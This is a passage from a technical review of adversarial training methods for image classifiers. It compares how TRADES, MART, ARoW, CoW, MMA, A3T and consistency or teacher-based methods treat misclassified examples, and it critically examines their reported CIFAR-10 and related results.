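LS is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each other class. Yang and colleagues chose LS because the penalties depend on the model's probabilities, which tend to be overconfident under ordinary cross-entropy.

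ARoW replaces the indicator 1[q_y < 1/2] with 2(1 − q_y), which is above 1 whenever the indicator is 1, so the bound still holds. Yang and colleagues then replace the consistency indicator with KL divergence, which they say they used to keep ARoW similar to TRADES. They acknowledge that KL divergence is not an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so the bound no longer holds. With two classes, for example, a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the prediction, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0008. The theorems therefore motivate the two losses but don't guarantee that a model with a low loss has a low robust error.

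### The penalties on examples A and B

These are the penalties at each method's usual setting for the misclassified example A and the correctly classified example B from the section on TRADES.

| Method | β | Penalty on A | Penalty on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 0.43 | 1.36 |
| MART | 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| ARoW | 3 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| CoW | 4 | 0.12 | 1.63 |

ARoW gives A more than twice the weight of B (0.9 against 0.4), but penalises A less because the attack changed the model's prediction on B much more. Any image the model misclassifies under attack gets a weight of at least 0.5, whether or not the model classified the clean image correctly. ARoW therefore targets vulnerable images in general, not only misclassified examples.

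The two methods differ more in their gradients. The next table gives the total push on A's logits from the label loss and the consistency term, with a smoothing strength of 0.2 for ARoW and CoW. It includes the gradient through the weight because the published ARoW algorithm differentiates the whole loss. A plus sign means training raises the logit.

| Method | Clean image: true class | Clean image: predicted class | Perturbed copy: true class | Perturbed copy: predicted class |
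|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.60 | −0.90 |
| ARoW | 0.00 | +0.37 | +0.58 | −0.85 |
| CoW | +0.38 | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.24 |

On the clean image, TRADES and ARoW both favour the wrong class, while CoW leaves the label loss strong enough to correct the mistake. However, CoW pushes much less on the perturbed copy. It also pushes down harder on confident correct predictions. On B, it pushes the true class's clean logit down by 1.35, compared with 0.86 for TRADES.

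### Results for ARoW

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it also beat TRADES by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 points on SVHN, where the network was a ResNet-18.

ARoW differs from TRADES in its label smoothing as well as its weight, so Yang and colleagues trained both methods with and without smoothing. They also tested averaging the model's weights over the later epochs.

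| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | ARoW: clean | ARoW: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no smoothing | 85.86% | 54.31% | 86.83% | 55.01% |
| Averaging and smoothing | 86.33% | 54.66% | 87.65% | 55.15% |
| No averaging, each method's usual label loss | 85.48% | 53.16% | 87.60% | 52.95% |

With the same label loss, ARoW gains 0.5 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack and 1.0 to 1.3 on clean images. Without averaging, only the clean gain remains. Yang and colleagues suggest that the changing weights make the averaged models more diverse, but they did not test this.

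A lighter penalty could also explain the clean gain, because ARoW at β = 3 multiplies the KL divergence by at most 6, whereas TRADES multiplies it by 6 on every image. Results at other values of β are partial evidence against this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ARoW at β = 2.5 matched the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 (49.66% against 49.63%) with 2.9 points more clean accuracy. With the larger network, ARoW also had a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES across the values of β tested.

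Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability that a plain adversarially trained model gives the true class under attack, to see which images benefit from ARoW. Where this probability was below 0.3, ARoW withstood ten-step PGD on 357 images and TRADES did so on 317, a larger relative gain than in any other group. The comparison with MART used AutoAttack and showed no gain in this hardest group, where ARoW had 148 robust images and MART had 150. Most of ARoW's lead over MART came from images with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, where ARoW had 865 robust images and MART had 729.

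ARoW's gains over TRADES were also largest in some of the harder classes. On cats, for example, clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.1%, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.1% to 30.2%. But on frogs, an easier class, PGD-20 accuracy fell from 67.8% to 63.6%.

### CoW against MART

CoW challenges MART more directly, because its weight grows with p_y while MART's shrinks. Yang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, using each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately.

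| Attack | MART | CoW | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 83.17% | 88.53% | 87.65% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 56.30% | 56.15% | 56.37% |
| Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits ratio | 51.87% | 54.79% | 55.17% |
| FAB | 51.28% | 56.67% | 56.69% |
| Square Attack | 58.59% | 61.88% | 63.50% |

CoW beats MART by more than five points on clean images and on three of the four attacks. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that MART's weight is suboptimal. But the methods also differ in their label loss, which is boosted cross-entropy on perturbed copies in MART and smoothed cross-entropy on clean images in CoW. Using clean images in the label loss could easily account for much of the gain in clean accuracy, and MART's margin term may explain its weakness against FAB and the difference-of-logits attack. The MART run also had a smaller weight decay than most of the other runs.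 Replacing p_y with 1 − p_y in CoW and changing nothing else would have isolated the effect of the weight.

ARoW and CoW are a better-controlled comparison because they share a label loss, though they differ in β and their weights are not exact opposites. CoW is 0.9 points better on clean images, while ARoW is 1.6 points better under Square Attack and less than half a point better under the other three attacks. Their similar results despite quite different weightings suggest that the label loss matters more than the direction of the weight.

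The paper also counts how many test images each method protects from AutoAttack. It groups the images by the probability that a plain adversarially trained model assigns to the true class when given the clean image.

| True-class probability | Protected by MART | Protected by CoW |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 78 | 59 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 322 | 346 |
| Above 0.7 | 4,958 | 5,072 |

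In the 0.3 to 0.5 group, which Yang and colleagues call "less correct", MART protects 19 more images than CoW. This is what its weighting is meant to achieve. But CoW protects 114 more in the top group, and the two lowest groups together supply fewer than 80 of the roughly 5,400 protected images. Extra robustness on the hardest images is therefore worth little if it costs even a small amount on the easy ones. (The MART column adds up to 53.6% of the test set, higher than the 51.84% in the paper's main results, so it probably comes from a different run.)

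### Weights in newer methods

Some methods from 2026 still give hard examples more weight, while others give them less. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, includes a loss that an agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote as a generalisation of MART. The loss applies ARoW's weight, 1 − q_y, to both a KL penalty and the cross-entropy on the perturbed copy, and adds unweighted cross-entropy on the clean image. The weighting helped on harder problems with many classes but destabilised training on MNIST.

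*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives hard examples less weight. It multiplies each image's contribution by exp(−s·f), where f is larger for more vulnerable images and s is a small constant. A large s would defeat the purpose of the training by concentrating it on the easiest images, so the paper suggests a value such as 0.001. At that value, an image whose f is 10 higher than another's gets only 1% less weight, so the method weights images almost equally unless f varies by hundreds.

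### MMA: no perturbation for misclassified examples

The simplest way to make training less demanding on misclassified examples is to leave them unperturbed. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) does this as part of a method that gives each image its own perturbation budget. It defines an image's margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, and trains the model to increase that margin up to a maximum, d_max.

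For each correctly classified image, the attack runs PGD and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the true class's probability drops to one half. The loss depends on the result:

- A misclassified example gets ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image.
- A correct example with a margin below d_max gets one third of the cross-entropy on the clean image plus two thirds of the cross-entropy at the point the search found.
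- A correct example with a larger margin gets only the clean third.

A misclassified example is already wrong without any perturbation, so its margin is zero. The method shrinks perturbations with the margin, so leaving such an example unperturbed is the natural limit. The method also keeps the perturbed copies from becoming extremely hard. When the search succeeds, the loss at the point it finds is about ln 2 (0.69), whereas the full attack on example A gives a loss of 2.30.

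Ding and colleagues argue that a fixed budget makes plain adversarial training ineffective on hard images. If the budget is larger than an image's margin, training lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary can still move closer to the image. They measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images by straight-line distance instead of the largest change to any channel. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 with a fixed budget, compared with 20.4% with MMA.

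The gain in robust accuracy was much smaller. With d_max at 32/255, MMA scored 47.18% under a combination of repeated PGD and transferred attacks at a budget of 8/255, compared with 46.47% for plain adversarial training and 52.92% for TRADES. At a budget of 16/255, MMA scored 18.91%, higher than both plain adversarial training (12.33%) and TRADES (18.23%).

Croce and Hein later measured MMA's accuracy at 41.44% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored 53.08%, almost the same as in the earlier test, so the original attacks were strong enough for TRADES but overstated MMA's accuracy by nearly six points. MMA's accuracy was 50.12% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 41.74% under the difference-of-logits version. Like MART, MMA is much weaker against attacks that aim at one wrong class at a time.

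These results can't show whether the exemption for misclassified examples caused the weakness, because MMA also changes the perturbations on correctly classified examples. The exemption is still a plausible contributor, because Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped sharply when they left misclassified examples unperturbed.

### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

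In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) weaken the attack instead of removing it. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD soon after the model misclassifies the image. The setting τ controls how many more steps PGD takes.

Suppose the full attack takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An image that the model first misclassifies after four steps gets four steps in total if τ = 0 and six if τ = 2. An image that the model never misclassifies gets all ten. An image misclassified before the attack starts already meets the stopping condition, so it stays unperturbed if τ = 0 and moves by at most a fifth of the budget if τ = 2.

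The method is meant to prevent what the paper calls cross-over mixture. Ten full PGD steps can move an image so far past the decision boundary that the network's internal features for it overlap with those of another class. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the features mixed heavily under ordinary PGD but not under the early-stopped version.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also justify the method with an upper bound on robust error. If the loss is at least 1 on every wrong prediction, the bound holds with the mildest successful perturbation, and a harsher one only loosens it. Robust error does not depend on how wrong the model is, so this is a fair argument against always maximising the loss. It doesn't show that a model trained on the mildest successful perturbations will also resist stronger ones.

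In experiments, clean accuracy fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. The method also needs less computation, because early in training most images fool the model within a few steps. The average number of steps rises as the model becomes more robust.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, friendly adversarial training had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for plain adversarial training. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* points out that the original comparison with plain adversarial training used only the last checkpoints. When it also compared the best checkpoints, early stopping raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

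### A3T: attacking the predicted label

PGD normally raises the loss on the true label y. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) instead uses PGD to raise the loss on the label that the model predicts for the clean image, then trains on the true label as usual. The two labels are the same for correctly classified examples, so nothing changes for them. On a misclassified example, the attack moves the image away from the wrong class, which often makes it easier to classify correctly.

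The paper proves that, for a linear model with two classes, A3T's adversarial copy of a misclassified example is never further from the decision boundary than the copy made by the usual attack. Suppose the correct score is positive, the model gives the image a score of −1, and the attack can change the score by 3. The usual attack moves the score to −4, while A3T moves it to +2, on the correct side of the boundary.

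With more than two classes, moving an image away from the predicted class does not always move it towards the true one. An image misclassified as a dog might end up misclassified as a deer. In example A, the attack would lower the second class's probability of 0.7, which could raise the probability of either of the other two classes.

Altinisik and colleagues believe that ordinary perturbations of misclassified examples cause overfitting, because a large network can bend its decision boundary around these extreme points. Their method, A3T, reached 88.98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, compared with 84.24% for a version of MART that used ordinary cross-entropy so that both methods had the same label loss. MART was more robust under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint (56.27% against 54.59%), but the two were almost level at the last one. A3T's accuracy still fell by 2.2 points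 between the checkpoints, and they conclude that misclassified examples are not the main cause of robust overfitting.

A3T also helped on some language tasks, with perturbations applied to the model's internal representation of the text. Its accuracy averaged over six tasks was 88.4% without an attack and 51.9% under attack, compared with 84.4% and 49.1% for plain adversarial training. Most of the gain without an attack came from one task on which plain adversarial training did very badly. Under attack, A3T was better on three tasks and slightly worse on the other three.

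### The three methods under AutoAttack

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. Waseda and colleagues list the figure for friendly adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested the first plain model, and the second is the stronger baseline of Yang and colleagues, without weight averaging.

| Method | Treatment of misclassified examples | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | No perturbation | 84.36% | 41.44% |
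| Friendly adversarial training | Few or no attack steps | 89.34% | 43.05% |
| A3T | Perturbation away from the predicted class | 88.98% | 52.07% |
| Plain, older model | Full attack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Plain, stronger baseline | Full attack | 86.88% | 51.35% |

MMA's network was much smaller than the others, which explains some of its deficit. Friendly adversarial training loses about a point of robustness and gains two points of clean accuracy compared with the older plain model. A3T leads the stronger baseline by only 0.7 points of robustness and 2.1 points of clean accuracy, although it seems to beat the older model by eight points of robustness. Differences in training code could explain the 0.7-point gap.

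The comparison between A3T and MART under AutoAttack also needs correcting. Altinisik and colleagues list MART at 83.62% clean accuracy and 55.69% under AutoAttack, where it is well ahead of their own method, A3T. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) reports the same clean accuracy for MART's released model, but 50.98% under AutoAttack. The lower figure fits the 49.11% that Waseda and colleagues measured after retraining MART, and it would put A3T ahead both on clean accuracy and under AutoAttack.

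Weakening the attack can also work alongside a consistency term. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in *Initial Query* lists a friendly adversarial training model with 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack, just above the 53.08% for TRADES. This model is probably the version that Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined with TRADES, since the clean accuracies are close. When Yang and colleagues added early stopping to TRADES on a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.83%, compared with 49.63% in their main ResNet-18 results, and clean accuracy was half a percentage point higher.

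Altinisik and colleagues advise against adding a consistency term to A3T. On a misclassified example, the term would pull the model's prediction for the perturbed copy towards the wrong class, while the label loss would pull it towards the right one. TRADES with early stopping avoids that conflict because it has no label loss on perturbed copies.

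## Consistency between attacked copies of an image and with an averaged model

In TRADES and MART, the model's mistake on a clean image becomes part of the target for the perturbed copy. Other methods compare the prediction on the perturbed copy with the prediction on a second perturbed copy, or with that of a model averaged over earlier stages of training. These methods mainly aim to prevent robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. They are also relevant to misclassified examples, because the images a model memorises late in training are often ones it previously misclassified.

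### Attacking two versions of the same image

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) starts from data augmentation, which randomly edits each training image so that the model rarely trains on the same version twice. Adversarial training normally uses only small shifts and horizontal flips, and Rice and colleagues had found that further augmentation did no better than early stopping. Tack's team tried AutoAugment, a more varied set of edits developed for ordinary training, and most of the overfitting disappeared.

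Their method adds a consistency term on top of these edits. For each training image, it does the following:

1. It draws two random augmentations of the image.
2. It attacks each version separately with ten-step PGD.
3. It averages the label losses on the two perturbed copies.
4. It sharpens the two predictions and adds a penalty on the difference between them.

With q₁ and q₂ for the predictions on the two perturbed copies, the loss is

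½ [CE(q₁, y) + CE(q₂, y)] + β JS(q̂₁, q̂₂)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two predictions to their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The hats mark predictions sharpened by dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5, which is equivalent to squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The weight β is 2 when the term is added to TRADES or MART on WideResNet-34-10, and 1 otherwise.

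Suppose the model gives one copy probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), with the true class first. Sharpening turns these into about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and (0.38, 0.60, 0.02), which raises the divergence between them from 0.023 to 0.088. The average label loss is 0.71, so the consistency term makes up only about 11% of the total loss.

If the model gives both copies the same wrong answer, the penalty is zero and the label loss still applies to both. If it gets only one copy right, the penalty pulls each prediction towards the other, including the right one towards the wrong one.

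### Why match attacked copies?

Matching the predictions on two clean augmentations of an image would be simpler than matching them on two attacked ones, and was already common in other areas of machine learning. Tack and colleagues compared the two options on CIFAR-10, using AutoAugment throughout and a PreAct-ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18.

| Consistency term | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 |
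|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Between clean copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| Between attacked copies | 86.45% | 56.38% |

Attacking only one of the two copies gave 53.20%, about as bad as attacking neither.

The paper's explanation is that an attack's direction contains information about the image. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the model's new answer was the wrong class to which it had given the highest probability on the clean image. For example, if that class is "dog" for a photograph of a cat, a successful attack usually changes the model's answer to "dog".

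Misclassified examples probably inflate this figure, because their strongest wrong class is the one the model already predicts, and an attack usually leaves that prediction unchanged. If the count covers the CIFAR-10 test set, where this model gets about 14% of images wrong before the attack and 44% after it, roughly three in ten of the failures were already misclassified before the attack. Without them, the share would be closer to two thirds, still far above the one in nine expected by chance.

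It is also unclear why this favours attacked copies, since the clean predictions contain the same ranking of wrong classes. The usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be enough to explain the results. Matching clean copies improves the model on clean images but does nothing directly for perturbed ones, and it gave 2.6 points more clean accuracy and 2.1 points less robustness.

### How much augmentation contributes

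An ablation in the same paper adds the parts of the method one at a time and measures PGD-100 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint.

| Training | PGD-100 |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.86% |
| With Cutout, which blanks out part of the image | 49.95% |
| With AutoAugment, which includes Cutout | 55.18% |
| With AutoAugment and the consistency term | 56.38% |

Augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained, and the consistency term accounts for the other 1.2. The full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across five random seeds, so the 1.2-point gain is probably real. Changing the temperature had an even smaller effect, with accuracy between 55.57% and 56.38% for every value from 0.5 to 5.

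The choice of checkpoint also strongly affects the apparent benefit. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with and without the method. The baselines use only shifts and flips, so the differences include the effect of AutoAugment.

| Dataset, network and base method | Last: without | Last: with | Best: without | Best: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18, plain | 40.43% | 48.57% | 47.63% | 49.05% |
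| The same, TRADES | 46.32% | 47.68% | 49.32% | 49.01% |
| The same, MART | 43.46% | 48.91% | 46.74% | 48.95% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, plain | 45.62% | 52.36% | 51.24% | 54.08% |
| The same, TRADES | 46.17% | 51.94% | 53.02% | 53.11% |
| The same, MART | 44.96% | 52.41% | 50.62% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18, plain | 19.85% | 24.55% | 25.38% | 25.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet-18, plain | 9.63% | 15.69% | 16.03% | 16.90% |

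In the first row, the gain is 8.1 points at the last checkpoint but 1.4 at the best one. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains are 4.7 and 0.1 points. The method largely prevents robust overfitting, but early stopping gives most of the same benefit without extra computation. Attacking two copies doubles the computation per epoch, although halving the number of epochs lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.07 points.

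The paper says that the method improves both the best and the last results in every case. The TRADES rows don't support this, since accuracy at the best checkpoint falls by 0.3 points on the smaller network and is almost unchanged on the larger one. TRADES already has a consistency term, so perhaps a second one adds little.

AutoAugment alone didn't help TRADES either. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.32% to 46.03%, apparently because the harder images made the model underconfident. Switching to AutoAugment halfway through training raised accuracy to 48.50%, higher than the consistency method's 47.68%.

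Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, later retrained the method and tested the best checkpoints, averaging the results over three runs. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74% for plain adversarial training. With WideResNet-28-10, it was slightly worse than plain adversarial training, at 50.83% compared with 50.96%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it improved on plain adversarial training by about half a percentage point with both networks.

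### Combining the term with MART

MART gives the most impressive PGD result in Tack and colleagues' paper. With the consistency method, its best WideResNet-34-10 checkpoint reached 64.95% under PGD-20, compared with 61.11% for plain training with the same method. Under AutoAttack, however, MART scored lower than plain training, at 53.33% against 54.08%.

With the method, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy widened from 6.7 to 11.6 points for MART, from 4.6 to 7.0 for plain training, and from 4.3 to 6.0 for TRADES. PGD accuracy therefore overstates the benefit for all three, and most of all for MART. MART was already weak against attacks that aim at a single wrong class, and the new term does not address this. The method still raised MART's AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points, so part of the improvement is real.

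The choice of divergence can make this problem much worse. Tack and colleagues used TRADES as the base method and replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with two alternatives.

| Divergence between the attacked copies | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.83% | 46.32% |
| Squared error | 54.32% | 47.30% |
| KL divergence | 53.58% | 43.25% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 55.00% | 47.68% |

Using KL divergence as the penalty raised PGD accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1. It also reduced the model's average confidence on clean images to 0.37, while the other models stayed above 0.56. Training seems to have lowered the penalty partly by making the model less confident about everything.

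### Other attack types and weight perturbation

A model trained against one kind of perturbation is often weak against others. Tack and colleagues tested their model with L2 attacks, which limit the straight-line distance between the original and attacked images, and L1 attacks, which limit the total change over all channels. They also compared their method with adversarial weight perturbation, another remedy for robust overfitting. The figures are for the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10, and the L2 and L1 rows use PGD-100.

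| Test | Plain | Weight perturbation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.57% | 80.34% | 86.45% |
| PGD-100 at the usual budget | 44.86% | 55.39% | 56.38% |
| AutoAttack at the usual budget | 40.43% | 49.60% | 48.57% |
| L2, budget 150/255 | 52.56% | 61.39% | 65.81% |
| L1, budget 4000/255 | 36.85% | 48.37% | 50.79% |

The 13.9-point improvement on L1 attacks is large, and the improvement for TRADES was even larger (from 29.58% to 48.32%). But weight perturbation, which doesn't involve matching augmented copies, improves the first result by 11.5 points on the same test. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar attacks therefore probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, however that is done.

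On CIFAR-10, weight perturbation is one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack, but the consistency method is six points more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the consistency method leads by less than half a point under AutoAttack and by about ten points on clean images. Trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, it scored 41.2% under attack, against 34.7% for weight perturbation. It might be expected to do better with little data because it generates new versions of each image.

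### Mixing two attacked copies

Wang, Ye and colleagues extend this idea by blending the two attacked copies into one image. They train the model so that its prediction on the blended image matches its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This lets the prediction change gradually as the image changes, whereas Tack and colleagues train the model to make the same prediction on both attacked copies.

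They combine this with weaker perturbations for "boundary" images, which the model classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, reducing or removing the perturbation on these images made almost no difference to robustness, and small perturbations gave better clean accuracy than full ones. Weakening the perturbations on all the other correctly classified images was very harmful. The experiment left misclassified examples unperturbed throughout, as MMA does, so it did not test the effect of perturbing them.

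Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the full method scored 47.94% with ResNet-18 and 51.76% with WideResNet-28-10, compared with 47.72% and 50.83% for Tack's method. TRADES scored 51.88% on the larger network. A variant that borrows MART's loss reached 52.10% there, but its clean accuracy was nearly five points lower. The differences on ResNet-18 are about the size of the variation between runs.

### Averaging predictions or weights over time

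Temporal ensembling compares the perturbed prediction with the model's own past. Dong and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting to memorised labels, keep a running average of the model's prediction on each clean training image. After every epoch, the new average is nine-tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the latest prediction, so it mostly reflects the last ten epochs or so. The loss is

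CE(q, y) + β ‖q − t‖²

where t is the average, rescaled to add up to 1, and the last term is the sum of the squared differences over all classes. The weight β rises gradually to 30. As *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes it, the term switches on near the first cut in the learning rate and stops the model from becoming confident on images with a large loss.

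With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. Robust overfitting, measured as the drop in accuracy between those checkpoints, fell from 5.9 points to 1.0. Unlike Tack's method, temporal ensembling gives a worthwhile gain even with early stopping, and it uses only the standard shifts and flips for data augmentation.

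Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, average the weights instead of the predictions. They keep a second copy of the network, called the teacher, alongside the model being trained, called the student. After every update, they set each teacher weight to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's current value. The average covers roughly the last thousand updates, or two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10. The loss has the same form as above, except that t is now the teacher's prediction on the clean image.

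The table shows results for several methods tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images at the end of training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training–test difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 points |
| Two attacked copies (Tack) | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 points |
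| Temporal ensembling | 82.56% | 50.30% | 18.76 points |
| Distillation plus averaged weights | 83.63% | 49.22% | 20.77 points |
| Averaged teacher | 83.56% | 50.75% | 17.41 points |

The last four methods are within 1.6 points of each other under AutoAttack. Dong's team measured the distillation method at 50.42%, so the laboratory running the test seems to affect the score about as much as the method does. The averaged teacher also raised TRADES from 49.57% to 51.16% on ResNet-18 and from 52.14% to 55.03% on WideResNet-28-10.

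Starting the consistency term at epoch 100, just after the first cut in the learning rate, gave 83.56% clean accuracy and 50.75% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 79.46% and 49.63% when it started in the first epoch. The teacher is often wrong early in training, so training the student to match its predictions then presumably slows learning.

### Separating the teacher's targets from averaged weights

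Zhang, Gao and colleagues use the averaged teacher as the final model. Averaging weights improves robustness even without a consistency term, but they found that a student without averaging had almost the same difference between training and test accuracy as the averaged model. They therefore credit the consistency term with reducing robust overfitting and the averaging with slightly increasing robust accuracy.

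*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) separates the two more cleanly. Its method, ADR, also keeps an averaged teacher but mixes the teacher's prediction into the label instead of adding a penalty. The paper's AutoAttack results follow.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
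| Plain | 48.81% | 52.12% | 28.45% |
| Averaged weights only | 49.93% | 53.97% | 30.22% |
| Teacher's targets only | 50.38% | 53.25% | 29.35% |
| Both | 50.85% | 54.10% | 30.46% |

On the larger network, averaging the weights helps more than learning from the teacher, whose targets add only 0.1 to 0.2 points once the weights are averaged. On ResNet-18, they add 0.9 points. Comparing an averaged model with an unaveraged baseline therefore overstates the benefit of the consistency term, particularly for large networks.

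### What the teacher does to a misclassified example

The two kinds of teacher method treat mistakes very differently. With the squared penalty at its full weight of 30, the student's best prediction stays close to the teacher's, even when the teacher is wrong. ADR does the opposite and trusts the teacher less when it makes a mistake. Its target is

λᵢ t + (1 − λᵢ) y, with λᵢ = λ − (t_max − t_y)

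where t is the teacher's softened prediction, t_max its highest probability and t_y the probability of the true label. If λᵢ would be negative, ADR sets it to zero. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training. When the teacher is right, t_max equals t_y and λᵢ is simply λ.

The next table applies both methods to examples A and B and to an image whose label is probably wrong, with the teacher's prediction assumed fixed and λ = 0.95.

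| Image | Teacher's prediction | Best prediction under the squared penalty | ADR's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, misclassified | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.68, 0.08) | (0.64, 0.315, 0.045) |
| B, correct | (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.91, 0.06, 0.02) | (0.91, 0.07, 0.03) |
| Probably mislabelled | (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) | (0.11, 0.89, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) |

B gets nearly the same target from both. On A, the squared penalty almost replaces the label with the teacher's mistake, although the student's best prediction is slightly better than the teacher's. The teacher then follows the student, so the two can still drift slowly towards the label. ADR always gives the label the highest probability. This corrects A, but it also means that ADR softens the label least when the teacher is most sure that it is wrong. The mislabelled image ends up with almost its original hard label. (ADR's softening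 makes a prediction as confident as the one in the last row less common.)

These differences may explain part of the results. ADR reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 points to 3.2, a much smaller reduction than with temporal ensembling, yet the two methods' best checkpoints were almost equally robust, at 50.38% and 50.59%. One would expect this if hard labels on difficult images reduced robustness mostly late in training. But the methods also differ in their schedules and in how they form the average, and nobody seems to have varied only the treatment of misclassified examples.

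### Teachers that cause overfitting

A teacher can also make robust overfitting worse. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained students on the predictions of an earlier run of the same network. The students overfitted less when the teacher was the best checkpoint and more when it was the last one. Teachers from other projects that were more robust sometimes harmed their students too.

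Lee and Chung trace this to a fixed group of difficult images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and used the checkpoint from each model's most robust epoch. All 60 models got the same 5,217 training images wrong. With WideResNet-34-10 the number was 1,559, so most of these images are evidently too hard for the smaller network rather than mislabelled. When Lee and Chung added more of these difficult images to the training set, up to 20%, robust overfitting became worse under plain adversarial training and under a confident teacher, but not under an uncertain one.

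Lee and Chung's theory describes how this could happen. It uses a two-layer network and two kinds of image, each with its own robust feature, and assumes the student can't represent one of those features. On images with that feature, a confident teacher's target is practically a hard label. The student can't fit it by learning the feature, so it memorises random noise in the image, which an attacker can exploit on new images. An uncertain teacher gives both classes a probability of one half, which the student can match without learning anything. They prove that robust error on new images with the learnable feature approaches zero with the uncertain teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one. The proof assumes the student's limitation, so evidence that real networks have it must come from the experiments.

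The main experiment used two teachers with five distillation methods. On the difficult images, one teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059, which is close to certainty, and the other's had an average of 1.882. A uniform guess among ten classes would have an entropy of 2.30.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
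| AutoAttack at the end of training | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher affected the student's robustness far more than the distillation method did. Across a larger collection of public models, a teacher's entropy on the difficult images also predicted its student's robustness well, while teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to have less robust students.

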